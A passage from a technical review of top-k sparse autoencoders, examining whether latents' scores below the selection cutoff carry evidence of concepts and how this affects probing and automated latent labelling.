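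A second penalty acts on all the positive scores of the same latents, including the selected ones. It divides the sum of these scores by the Euclidean length of the vector they form. Scores of 5 and 5 give a ratio of 1.41, while 9 and 1 give 1.10, so the penalty favours a few high scores over many moderate ones. It improved monosemanticity less than the first penalty, but reconstructions degraded less when Jacquier and colleagues kept fewer than k latents.

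### The penalty may also remove evidence of crowding

The off-support penalty does not depend on whether a latent's concept is present. It pushes a positive score of 5 down as hard as a score of 0.5, and genuine support as hard as leakage. If the penalty brings a crowded-out latent's score to zero, the latent's gate closes, and the sign of the score no longer shows that the latent had any support.

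The earlier model of absorption shows how this could happen. In that model, the parent latent scores 1 − δ on the input p + c, and the reconstruction is exact for every δ. The ordinary top-k training loss doesn't depend on the parent's score as long as it stays below the cutoff. The new penalty adds λ(1 − δ), which is smallest at δ = 1, where the score is zero. The penalty could therefore hide existing absorption and also encourage more of it, but Jacquier and colleagues didn't measure absorption.

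However, the penalty may remove leakage faster than genuine support. Images that contain the latent's concept but don't activate it probably resemble the images that do. Lowering the latent's score on the first group would then lower its output on the second, which would increase the reconstruction loss. Leakage from an unrelated concept is easier to remove, because the encoder row can change in that concept's direction without affecting the latent's own examples much. If leakage does fall faster, the positive scores that remain would be better evidence of the latent's concept than before.

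With ImageNet's labels, an analyst could take a latent that responds mostly to one class, collect the images on which it doesn't fire, and compare its scores on images of that class with its scores on the others. Doing this for autoencoders trained from the same seed with and without the penalty would show whether the penalty lowers scores more on images of that class or on the others. The comparison should use the scores from before the ReLU, so that it includes latents whose scores the penalty has pushed below zero.

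### When k is too small, latents mix features

*Sparse but Wrong* shows that too small a k can distort the latents' directions. So far, we have assumed that each latent's direction matches its concept and asked only whether the latent fires. The paper's experiments use artificial data with known features, so each trained latent can be compared with the true features.

The smallest experiment has five features in perpendicular directions, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. Feature f₀ tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. A second SAE started from the correct solution but trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of f₀. When f₀ instead tended to occur without the others, those latents acquired a negative component of f₀.

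This mixing lowers the reconstruction loss. In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of which are present on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions limited to the same L0. Five active latents can't represent 11 features separately, but each can include parts of the features that usually occur with its own. If mixing compensates for the latents excluded by k, competition also affects the latents that fire.

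Mixing can make a latent's score too high or too low. The study shows mixing in the decoder columns, and we expect the encoder rows to change similarly. Suppose the encoder row for f₁'s latent is f₁ + 0.3f₀. On the input 10f₀, the latent scores 3 although f₁ is absent. If the row is instead f₁ − 0.3f₀, the latent scores −1 on the input 2f₁ + 10f₀ although f₁ is present. Because the two features are perpendicular, a correct encoder would make neither error.

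Raising k afterwards doesn't fully repair the damage, even if training continues. Many latents remained wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to the correct value of 11, whereas the SAE learned the right features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11. Makhzani and Frey's schedule lowers k from a large starting value, which is the safer direction. Raising k only at test time doesn't change the weights, so it may let a crowded-out latent fire but can't separate features that the latent has already mixed.

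To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, *Sparse but Wrong* looks at latents that should be inactive. It computes the dot product of each centred activation vector with every decoder column, sorts the results from highest to lowest, and takes the value at a rank beyond the plausible number of active latents, such as 16,000 for an SAE with 32,768 latents. If each latent matches a single feature, this value should be close to zero, because most features are absent from most inputs. In the experiment with 50 features, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

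For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Detecting labelled concepts from a few latents also worked best near that point. Most public SAEs in the study's survey had an L0 below 100. The experimental results are good evidence against very small values of k, though the true features of a language model are unknown and the argument assumes that each one is a single direction.

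There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most projections were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group exceeded 10. The study suggests that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK SAEs can't give each latent its own threshold, but they can adjust each latent's bias, and their biases varied more widely than those of JumpReLU SAEs. This is another reason to compare a latent's score with its own usual range before comparing it with other latents' scores.

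### A larger test with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, extended this approach to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features overlap and correlate, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. Each input contains 34 features on average. They trained SAEs on 200 million samples, varying L0 from 15 to 45. They used 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

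They matched each latent to the feature closest to its decoder column and tested whether it fired when that feature was present. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two averages may cover different features, but the gap is large.

A logistic-regression probe also uses a single flat boundary. Its high F1 therefore shows that one encoder row and one threshold are usually enough to detect a frequent feature, so the SAE's errors must come mainly from the rows and cutoffs it learned. But we can't tell from the F1 gap how many errors came from crowding, because training also strongly favors mixing features when an SAE has a quarter as many latents as features.

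As L0 rose, recall increased and precision fell. We would expect this if the lower ranks contain both latents whose features are present and latents with leakage. But each L0 value came from a separately trained SAE, so the encoder rows changed too.

Another experiment varied how strongly each feature appears. With more variation, the SAEs recovered the features' directions better but detected individual occurrences worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the worse detection to weak occurrences that are hard to tell from overlap with other features. A low positive score in a language model's SAE could likewise come from either a weak occurrence or overlap, even when the latent's direction is right.

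The benchmark also suggests caution about subtracting active latents one at a time. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but recovered and detected features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but their F1 fell, apparently because they had learned to use the overlaps between features. A rescored value can therefore improve the reconstruction without showing that the latent's concept is present.

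### Selection rules meant to reduce crowding

BatchTopK selects the highest scores across all latents and tokens in a batch. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with very high scores displace more informative ones with moderate scores. Its alternative, Sampled-SAE, first rates each latent by its scores across the whole batch and puts the best K × ℓ latents in a pool, then applies BatchTopK within that pool. With K = 50 and ℓ = 4, only 200 latents can fire in that batch. At the largest possible ℓ, the pool contains every latent and the method is the same as ordinary BatchTopK.

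A latent can have a positive pre-activation and the highest score on a token but still output zero, because its scores on the rest of the batch were too low to admit it to the pool. Sign and rank don't explain this zero, so the analyst also has to record whether the latent was in the pool.

Oozeer and colleagues trained the SAEs on 25 million tokens of activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M. With ℓ between 3 and 5, two of the rating rules gave better concept detection than BatchTopK but modestly worse reconstruction. They also reduced absorption and produced two to three times as many latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. BatchTopK had a better trade-off between reconstruction and automated interpretability scores.

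The small pool partly explains the increase in frequently firing latents. A batch of n tokens has n × K slots, so each of the K × ℓ latents in the pool fires on an average of n/ℓ tokens, or 20% of the batch when ℓ = 5. The latents in the pool can change between batches, but a small pool makes frequent firing likely even if the lottery was never a problem.

The rating rules don't clearly penalize rare, high scores either. One uses the square root of the sum of a latent's squared scores, and the other uses that sum plus a constant. Both rank latents in the same order, so they should select the same pool from the same scores. A latent scoring 100 on 5% of inputs has an average squared score of 500, while one scoring 10 on half the inputs has an average of 50, so the rare latent gets the higher rating. Oozeer and colleagues write that it would get the lower one. The improvements may be real,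 but this calculation undermines the proposed explanation for them.

Oozeer and colleagues also tested the lottery directly on artificial data with 1,024 features that varied in frequency and strength. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, and Sampled-SAE did substantially worse. They were still investigating unstable training and had not yet measured which features each method recovered.

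Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, address the fixed number of slots instead. A small network predicts a separate k for each input:

k̂ = σ(MLP(x)) · k_max

MLP is a network with one hidden layer, and σ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. In Stępień and colleagues' examples, a single object on a plain background gets a low value, and an image with text and several objects gets a high one. A penalty applies when the average k̂ approaches or exceeds a chosen budget, so the SAE can use more latents on complex inputs only if it uses fewer on others.

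During training, SoftSAE gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights on each input add up to k̂. With k̂ = 2 and scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 0.2, the weights might be 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08. The third latent then contributes 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 to the reconstruction and receives a gradient. The reconstruction loss can therefore adjust positive scores that would miss the top-k cutoff, which it can't do in ordinary top-k.

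The soft weights also let the SAE use far more than k̂ latents. Ten thousand latents with a weight of 0.001 count as only 10 toward k̂, and together they can carry a lot of information. Near the end of training, Stępień and colleagues therefore freeze the network that predicts k̂ and switch to ordinary top-k selection, which they also use after training. In the finished SAE, a latent with a positive score can still rank too low to be selected, and its margin now depends on the predicted k̂ as well as on the other latents' scores. A predicted k̂ that is too low would exclude latents just as a fixed k does.

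### Which studies looked below the cutoff

Most of these studies infer competition from its effects. Makhzani and Frey, Gao and colleagues, and Balagansky and colleagues let lower-ranked latents fire and measured classifier accuracy or reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured which latents fired. Oozeer and colleagues chose the pool using scores from the whole batch but judged the result by the latents' outputs. The case for SoftSAE starts from the observation that some inputs contain more concepts than others, which makes crowding plausible but does not measure it.

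Jacquier and colleagues inspected scores below the cutoff but averaged them by rank, so their curves don't show what happened to any particular latent. *Sparse but Wrong* measured projections onto the decoder columns of inactive latents. These projections equal the encoder's scores only if each encoder row matches its decoder column and the latent has no bias.

None of these studies separated the scores below the cutoff by whether the latent's concept was present. This would be straightforward with SynthSAEBench, whose data record every feature on every input. For each latent, a researcher could compare its scores on inputs where its feature is present but the latent is not selected with its scores on inputs that lack the feature but activate the same other latents. If the two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, a positive score below the cutoff would be weak evidence of crowding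 even in this simplified setting.

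## Whether discarded scores help to detect concepts

If the scores below the cutoff contain useful information, a classifier that receives them should detect concepts better than one that receives only the latents' outputs. Two OpenAI researchers, Tillman and Mossing (2025), compared these two kinds of classifier on GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. The comparison was a side experiment in a study of how to monitor a language model for harmful or false text.

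### Probes on GPT-4o

Their SAE had about 512,000 latents and k = 64. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of the base model's activations and then on 7.7 billion tokens from chats. They took the activations for the probes from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model and tested four tasks:

| Task | Texts | Test examples (positive + negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand | 149 + 373 |
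| Violence | The same passages | 222 + 300 |
| Wrong answers | GPT-4o's answers to factual questions from SimpleQA | 1,013 + 1,017 |
| Sentiment | About 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 + 835 |

For SimpleQA, whose questions were picked to be hard for GPT-4o, they sampled five answers to each question. They kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, and put no question in both the training and test sets.

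A probe takes one list of numbers per text, but a text has many tokens, so Tillman and Mossing either used the last token alone or max-pooled, taking each latent's highest value across all the tokens. They then averaged each latent separately over the positive and negative training examples, kept the 1,000 latents whose averages differed most, and trained a logistic regression on those. The number of latents mattered little, and for harassment, with plenty of training data, 10 did about as well as 1,000. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

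The "before" probes used the pre-activations. The SAE had trained with top-k, but for the "after" probes Tillman and Mossing replaced top-k with a single threshold for all latents, set so that 64 latents fire per token on average. A global threshold like this replaces BatchTopK after training, but it is a rougher substitute for per-input top-k.

On sentiment, the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes with few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that most of the signal is at the last token and that the other tokens mainly add noise. Using only the last token improved the SAE probe, and a last-token probe on pre-activations was competitive with one on the raw activation. Tillman and Mossing report that their two most successful SAE methods were last-token pre-activations and max-pooled outputs, which implies that pre-activations did better than outputs at the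 last token.

That is plausible because so few latents fire. If we drew 1,000 of the 512,000 latents at random, only about one token in eight would activate at least one of them. The latents chosen for a task surely fire more often on relevant text, but many will still be zero on any given token.

The advantage disappeared after max-pooling. Tillman and Mossing found no substantial difference between probes on pre-threshold and post-threshold scores. They could have missed a small difference, because with 149 positive and 373 negative passages, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, though comparing both probes on the same passages removes some of that noise.

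### What pooling hides

Most of this agreement follows from arithmetic. Let J be the threshold function, which outputs the score if it exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. For any threshold of zero or more, a higher score never gives a lower output, so

max over tokens of J(score) = J(max over tokens of score)

Both probes therefore receive the same value for any latent that exceeds the threshold anywhere in the passage. They can differ only on latents that stay below the threshold on every token. The moderation passages are often hundreds of tokens long, and the SAE keeps about 19,200 activations in a passage of 300 tokens, so a relevant latent has many chances to fire.

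Top-k doesn't have this property, because its cutoff changes from token to token. Here is one latent on a passage of three tokens, with invented numbers:

| Token | Score | Top-k cutoff | Output under top-k | Output with a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (last) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | 5 | – | 3 | 5 |

The threshold sets the scores of 3 and 1 to zero, but the pooled value stays at 5. A last-token probe would get 0 instead of 1. Top-k discards the score of 5 because other latents score higher on that token, and the pooled value falls to 3. The experiment could not detect this kind of loss, because no latent's output depended on other latents' scores.

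The pooled result supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that when a latent never crosses the threshold in a passage, its highest score there adds little to the classifier. Someone who monitors whole conversations can probably keep the outputs and discard the other scores. It remains open whether a low score on a particular token is evidence of a concept on that token. The comparison is also not exact, because Tillman and Mossing ranked the latents separately for each kind of input, so the two probes may have used different sets of 1,000 latents.

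### A probe on scores is also a probe on the activation

The last-token result looks more favourable to the discarded scores, but there is a serious objection to reading it that way. Each score is an affine function of the activation vector, meaning a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant. If we write all the scores as z = Wx + b, a linear probe with weights v and constant c computes

v · z + c = (Wᵀv) · x + (v · b + c)

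The right-hand side is a linear probe on x. A linear probe on the raw activation could find anything that a linear probe on the scores finds, so it is unsurprising that the two were competitive. A probe on the scores of 1,000 latents can use at most 1,000 directions of the activation space. That restriction may help it when there are few training examples, but can't give it information that x lacks.

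A probe on the scores can succeed even if no single latent responds usefully to the concept. Suppose the activation has two entries. The first, x₁, varies between 0 and 20 for unrelated reasons, and the second, x₂, is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Two latents score

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂

z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂

Either score alone is nearly useless for detecting the concept, which changes it by only 0.2. But 5(z₁ − z₂) = x₂, so a probe on both scores detects the concept perfectly. If the cutoff is 15 and x₁ is 10, both latents output zero, and a probe on the outputs can't detect the concept. A probe on the scores before selection would do much better, even though neither latent's discarded score marks the concept by itself.

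The last-token result shows that the encoder rows of the chosen latents preserve the direction that separates positive from negative reviews. A useful control would replace the trained encoder with 1,000 random rows. Random rows also preserve much of the information in a vector, so if they did equally well, training the encoder would have added nothing to the result.

The objection is weaker for max-pooled scores. Each latent's maximum may come from a different token, so the pooled list isn't an affine function of any one activation vector. Pooling also substantially improved probes on SAE outputs, whereas taking the maximum of each raw activation entry made probes worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) chose latents by the same difference in averages but used only the last token. According to Tillman and Mossing, that study found little or no benefit from SAEs except with pooling.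 These results are decent evidence that a latent's high values are individually meaningful, because the maximum of an arbitrary mixture of directions would be of little use. However, top-k selection mostly keeps those high values anyway.

### The test for a single latent

To test whether a discarded score indicates a concept, we have to use a single latent instead of a probe that can combine several. An analyst would choose one latent for a labelled concept, using data separate from the test set, and record its score and output on every test input. The analyst would then compare two detectors. One predicts the concept when the latent fires, and the other predicts it when the score exceeds a threshold, set on separate data so that both detectors have the same precision. If the score detector has higher recall, top-k selection is discarding evidence about this concept.

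If the discarded scores are informative, then even among inputs where the latent outputs zero, an input with the concept should score higher than one without it more than half the time.

Choosing the latent whose outputs best match the labels favours the outputs, and choosing it by scores favours the scores, so the analyst should run the test with each selection method.

Even informative scores may make poor detectors. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the latent outputs zero on 40 inputs that contain the concept and 880 that don't. Its score is positive on 30 of the 40 (75%) and 70 of the 880 (8%), so an AUROC on these inputs would be high. But an analyst who counted all 100 inputs with a positive losing score as detections would be wrong on 70 of them.

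No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include this comparison for a top-k SAE, though several include similar ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report the silent latents' scores on tokens that start with other letters, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only the latents' outputs.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of latents, which is very similar to recall. They had language models write new texts with the same semantic properties as a latent's activating examples, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Many latents that looked interpretable often failed to fire. Human raters confirmed that the missed texts resembled the original examples. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, across seven varieties of SAE. Recording the latent's score on each missed text would take almost no extra work and would show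 how many misses were close to the cutoff. Testing whether those scores help to detect the concept would also require texts without it.

An SAE can miss a concept even when latents don't compete for selection. In an experiment on artificial data, Bolik and colleagues recorded which latents of a ReLU SAE fired on each of two features alone, and then on both together. The combined input rarely activated a latent outside the expected set, but some expected latents did not fire. The effect was moderate, with recall mostly between 0.8 and 1. They suggest that latents which mix several features can fall below the ReLU's threshold when those features occur together. Similar misses could occur in a top-k SAE, so an analyst should count latents that fall below the threshold separately before attributing misses to top-k selection.

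### Moderate scores and strong scores

Research on concept directions outside SAEs suggests what the test might find. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) trained concept directions on labels and scored every token of an image or text by its dot product with each direction. Most tokens that belonged to a concept scored no higher than tokens that didn't. On one image collection, at most about 40% of a concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the other tokens' scores.

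The few highest scores were much more reliable. Predicting a concept whenever any token's score passed a high threshold gave an F1 of 0.83 on the COCO photographs, against 0.69 for the next best method, asking the model directly. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of scores on the concept's own tokens passed the threshold.

If moderate scores are this unreliable for a direction trained on labels, a latent's scores below the cutoff are unlikely to do better. But low thresholds do especially badly in this task because a single token above the threshold flags the whole text. If each token without the concept has an independent 1% chance of passing, a text of 300 such tokens has a 95% chance of a false alarm. A score can therefore be fairly informative about its own token and still be useless for deciding whether a concept occurs anywhere in a long text.

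The pattern did not hold for SAEs. Goldberg and colleagues matched each concept to the latent that detected it best on validation data, using one pretrained SAE for images and several for text. The highest token score and the average over all tokens did about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.578 and 0.579 on COCO and 0.631 for both on a set of software reviews. Performance also changed little with the threshold. They suggest that sparsity training had already suppressed the weak responses and shrunk the strong ones, which would leave less contrast between them. They did not compare a latent's scores before and after its activation function, so this explanation is untested.

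### Groups of latents and edited images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, come closest to the single-latent test in scale, with 312 labelled bird attributes and 80 kinds of object in COCO. They trained SAEs on image embeddings, including top-k and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32, and counted a latent as active when its output was above zero.

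They then matched each label either to the single latent with the highest F1 or to a group of up to three latents. To build a group, their algorithm picks the latent that best fits the label, weighting precision above recall. It sets aside the labelled images on which that latent fires, picks the next latent for the remaining images, and stops when F1 no longer improves. A group counts as active when any member fires, so the added latents catch images that the first one misses, whereas Zhang and colleagues' units remove false alarms.

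Groups of latents detected concepts better than single latents for every kind of SAE on both datasets. This may be partly because single latents fire too rarely. With 1,024 latents and k = 32, the average latent fires on about 3% of images, while the average bird attribute applies to about 10%. A latent that fired on 3% of images, all of which had the attribute, would have an F1 of only 0.47. Three such latents that fired on different images could together reach about 0.95. The best-matching latents may fire more often than average, however. Discarded scores could help if a latent's score were also high on the images with the attribute where it doesn't fire, because a lower threshold would then detect those images without a group.

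All the SAEs remained well below linear probes trained on the labels. This gap can't be attributed to top-k selection alone, because the latents' directions may also fit the attributes poorly. Training with a larger k didn't close it. For top-k SAEs with 1,024 latents, the match with bird attributes was best at k = 16 or 32 and fell sharply beyond that. On COCO, it held steady up to k = 32 and then fell. If the main problem were that relevant latents were crowded out of the top k, a larger k should have helped, though each k required a newly trained encoder, which may have learned different latents.

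Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change only one attribute, such as turning a bird's plain breast spotted. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes, where the edit removed one kind of object. Their score rises when latents matched to an added attribute switch on and when latents matched to a removed attribute switch off. For top-k SAEs on birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded to the edits much worse, while JumpReLU SAEs with groups of latents stayed roughly stable.

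Competition could produce this difference. An edit can correctly raise a top-k latent's score but raise the cutoff more, so the latent stays inactive. A JumpReLU latent has a fixed threshold, so it can't fail this way. However, the JumpReLU SAEs' performance also declined on COCO at the largest dictionary size, so competition can't be the whole explanation.

Another of their measurements is evidence against a large effect. They checked how often latents matched to untouched attributes switched on or off after an edit. If edits regularly moved the cutoff enough to switch these latents, top-k SAEs should have been less stable than JumpReLU SAEs, but the rates were nearly the same, at 18% and 20% for birds and 12% and 11% for COCO. Recording each matched latent's score and the cutoff on both images of a pair would show more directly whether a latent switched off because its own score fell or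 because the cutoff rose.

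## Which inputs count as a latent's examples

The tests so far start from a known concept and look for a latent that detects it. To label an unfamiliar latent, an analyst instead looks for what the inputs that activate it have in common. The label therefore depends on which inputs count as activating the latent, and a top-k SAE allows several reasonable definitions.

### How a latent gets its label

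People can label a latent by reading the texts that activate it, but a dictionary may hold millions of latents, so researchers usually use a language model instead. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source pipeline for this, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it fired, listed the activation strengths, and prompted Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern briefly. They estimated that labelling a million latents this way would cost $200.

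A language model then scores the label on new excerpts. In detection, it uses the label to decide whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a classifier that should accept activating excerpts and reject the others. They scored each label on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. For an SAE on Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, the median accuracy was 0.74 in detection and 0.76 in fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random labels.

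The choice of examples can change the label even when the latent fires on all of them. From one latent's strongest activations, the model wrote a label about buffers that separate or protect things. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers with an accuracy of 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and possession with an accuracy of 0.54. Across more than 500 latents, examples from the whole range led to better labels on average.

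That range ends where the latent's output becomes zero. Examples from just below that point might complete the label of a latent like the first, but would probably make the label of a latent like the second less precise.

### Four example sets

Let z be a latent's score on an input, c the cutoff on that input, m a margin that the analyst chooses, and θ a fixed threshold. For an SAE that has finished training, there are four natural example sets:

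| Set | Condition | Effect of k | Effect of rival latents | Effect of the batch under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | z > 0 and z ≥ c | A larger k lowers c and can add inputs | Higher-scoring rivals raise c and can remove inputs | Other inputs in the batch change c |
| Margin | z > 0 and z ≥ c − m | Same as for the surviving set | Same as for the surviving set | Same as for the surviving set |
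| Threshold | z > θ | None once θ is fixed | None | None once θ is fixed |
| Positive-score | z > 0 | None | None | None |

Training with a different k would change the encoder and therefore all four sets. The last column applies only during training, before the global threshold replaces BatchTopK selection.

The surviving set lies inside the margin set, which lies inside the positive-score set. A threshold set with θ of at least zero also lies inside the positive-score set, but it and the surviving set can each include inputs that the other leaves out. The margin can also be measured in ranks instead of score units, so that the margin set includes, for example, every input on which the latent ranks no more than 30 places below the cutoff. Ranks are easier to compare between SAEs whose scores have different scales.

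Competition from other latents matters most when an input gains content. Bolik and colleagues point out that a top-k SAE can't represent "yellow shovel" by activating all the latents for "shovel" and adding some for "yellow", because once k latents are active, every new one displaces another. "Yellow shovel" can therefore be in a shovel latent's positive-score set but not in its surviving set.

All the inputs in a BatchTopK batch share one cutoff, so a latent that fires on an input where it scores 3 also fires on any input in the batch where it scores 6. A latent can fire at 3 and not at 6 if the two inputs are in different batches, or on any two inputs under per-input top-k.

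### Eight inputs and one latent

Suppose an analyst is studying a latent whose concept is rain. Each text below ends at the italicized word because the model has processed nothing after that word when it computes the latent's score there. The scores and cutoffs are invented and apply to that word. The margin is 1 and the threshold is 3.2.

| Input | Score | Cutoff | About rain | Survives | Within margin | Above threshold | Positive score |
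|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Last night it *rained* | 9.0 | 4.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. In Lima, the cup final stopped for *rain* | 6.0 | 7.0 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. More *rain* | 3.0 | 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4. Mañana habrá *lluvia* (Spanish for "rain") | 3.5 | 5.5 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 5. The last *train* | 2.8 | 2.0 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
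| 6. The road is closed by *snow* | 4.5 | 5.0 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Please pay the *invoice* | 0.6 | 5.0 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 8. The judge *resigned* | −2.0 | 4.5 | no | no | no | no | no |

The four sets then compare as follows:

| Set | Inputs | Size | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
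| Threshold | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Positive-score | 1 to 7 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Input 2 has the second-highest score but drops out of the surviving set, because the latents for Lima, football and the stoppage raise the cutoff to 7. Input 3 scores half as much, and "train" scores only 2.8, but both stay in. Few other latents score highly on input 3 because it is only two words long.

An analyst who reads only the inputs on which the latent survives top-k sees "rained", "rain" and "train", and could reasonably conclude that the latent responds to the letters r-a-i-n. The threshold set contains "rained", "rain", "lluvia" and "snow", which suggest that it responds to wet weather.

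The selection removes two inputs about rain and two that aren't, so by the error identity the total number of errors stays at three. The positive-score set has a recall of 1 only because every rain input in the example has a positive score. In a real SAE, some rain inputs would probably have closed gates.

The threshold set has the highest precision here, but that depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 4, the set would contain inputs 1, 2 and 6. Its precision and recall would then equal those of the surviving set, though the two sets would share only input 1. Two rules with the same precision and recall can therefore lead to different labels.

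### When a correct label loses marks

Suppose the label is "mentions of rain" and the scoring model applies it perfectly, accepting inputs 1 to 4 and rejecting the rest. A pipeline that uses the surviving set treats inputs 1, 3 and 5 as activating and the other five as negative examples. The label matches this classification on five of the eight inputs. It is marked wrong on "train", where the latent fires without any mention of rain, and on inputs 2 and 4, which are about rain but on which other latents outrank this one.

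Counting every positive score as activating leaves the label right on five of eight inputs, because it makes the label right on inputs 2 and 4 but wrong on "snow" and "invoice".

Reporting the outranked inputs as a separate class is more informative. The label is right on three of the other four inputs, which shows how well it predicts when the latent fires. Two of the four outranked inputs are about rain, which shows how often the latent's concept occurs when other latents keep the latent from firing.

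The size of this problem depends on how a pipeline chooses negative examples. Suppose a concept occurs in one excerpt in 1,000 and its latent fires on 60% of those. Only about 0.04% of the non-activating excerpts then contain the concept, so a random set of 100 negatives has about a 4% chance of including one. Random negatives therefore lower the scores of few correct labels for rare concepts.

But random negatives are also an easy test. Paulo and colleagues note that such negatives rarely contain the word that activates a latent, so they can't show whether the latent responds to the word everywhere or only in a certain context. One remedy they suggest is to take counterexamples from latents with similar decoder directions. Such latents tend to score highly on the same inputs, so we would also expect many of these counterexamples to be outranked inputs. If half of 100 such negatives contained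 the concept, a perfect label would get only 150 of 200 excerpts right.

Fuzzing may also have the problem more often than detection, because it works with individual tokens. A latent may fire on the first "rain" in an excerpt but fall outside the top k on the second. Detection counts the whole excerpt as activating, while fuzzing may treat the second "rain" as a wrongly marked token.

Some methods write new texts from the label and check whether the latent fires on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that the public website Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the latent, but texts written from a narrower label, about the Dart programming language, activated it strongly. This is good evidence that the first label was too broad. Without such a comparison, a zero in a top-k SAE could also mean that the text fits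 the label but other latents scored higher.

The choice of which inputs count as examples also matters when a latent is evaluated without a written label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes judging a latent directly from its activating texts, for example by asking a model to find the intruder among them. Suppose the latent responds to rain, and the intruder is a text about rain on which other latents outranked it and kept it out of the top k. The model may fail to find the intruder even though the latent's examples are coherent.

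Pipelines can also make labels look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write rules for the main latent of each first letter. The rule for b scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but reached an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample had equal numbers of tokens from each group, so it hardly penalised broad descriptions. The latent also fires on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", where b is not the first letter. A latent's surviving set can therefore be wider than the concept an analyst has in mind, as well as narrower when other latents displace it from the top k.

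Anyone who reports a label's score should therefore state the activation rule, the value of k or the threshold, and the source of the negatives. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four details of the evaluation: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these changed the scores more than the variety of SAE did, on both language models and all four metrics. In simulation, where a model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores on Pythia-160M, and the SAE variety for less than 7%. They didn't vary which inputs count as activating, so the size of that effect is unknown.

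The outranked class also needs to be divided by margin or percentile. If a latent has a positive score on 5% of 10 million tokens and fires on 0.1%, it has 10,000 surviving inputs and 490,000 outranked ones. A random sample of the outranked ones would consist mostly of inputs with weak scores and show little about those near the cutoff.

### The case for the surviving set

Gao and colleagues' evidence that examples are more coherent under top-k comes from a version of Neuron to Graph, which describes a latent with short token patterns. The method takes up to 16 random activating texts and trims each to the shortest ending that still activates the latent at least at half strength. It then replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards.

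In this test, recall is the share of a latent's firings that the patterns predict, and precision is the share of predicted firings that occur. Top-k SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0, with slightly lower precision (more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure). Gao and colleagues conclude that top-k latents have fewer spurious activations.

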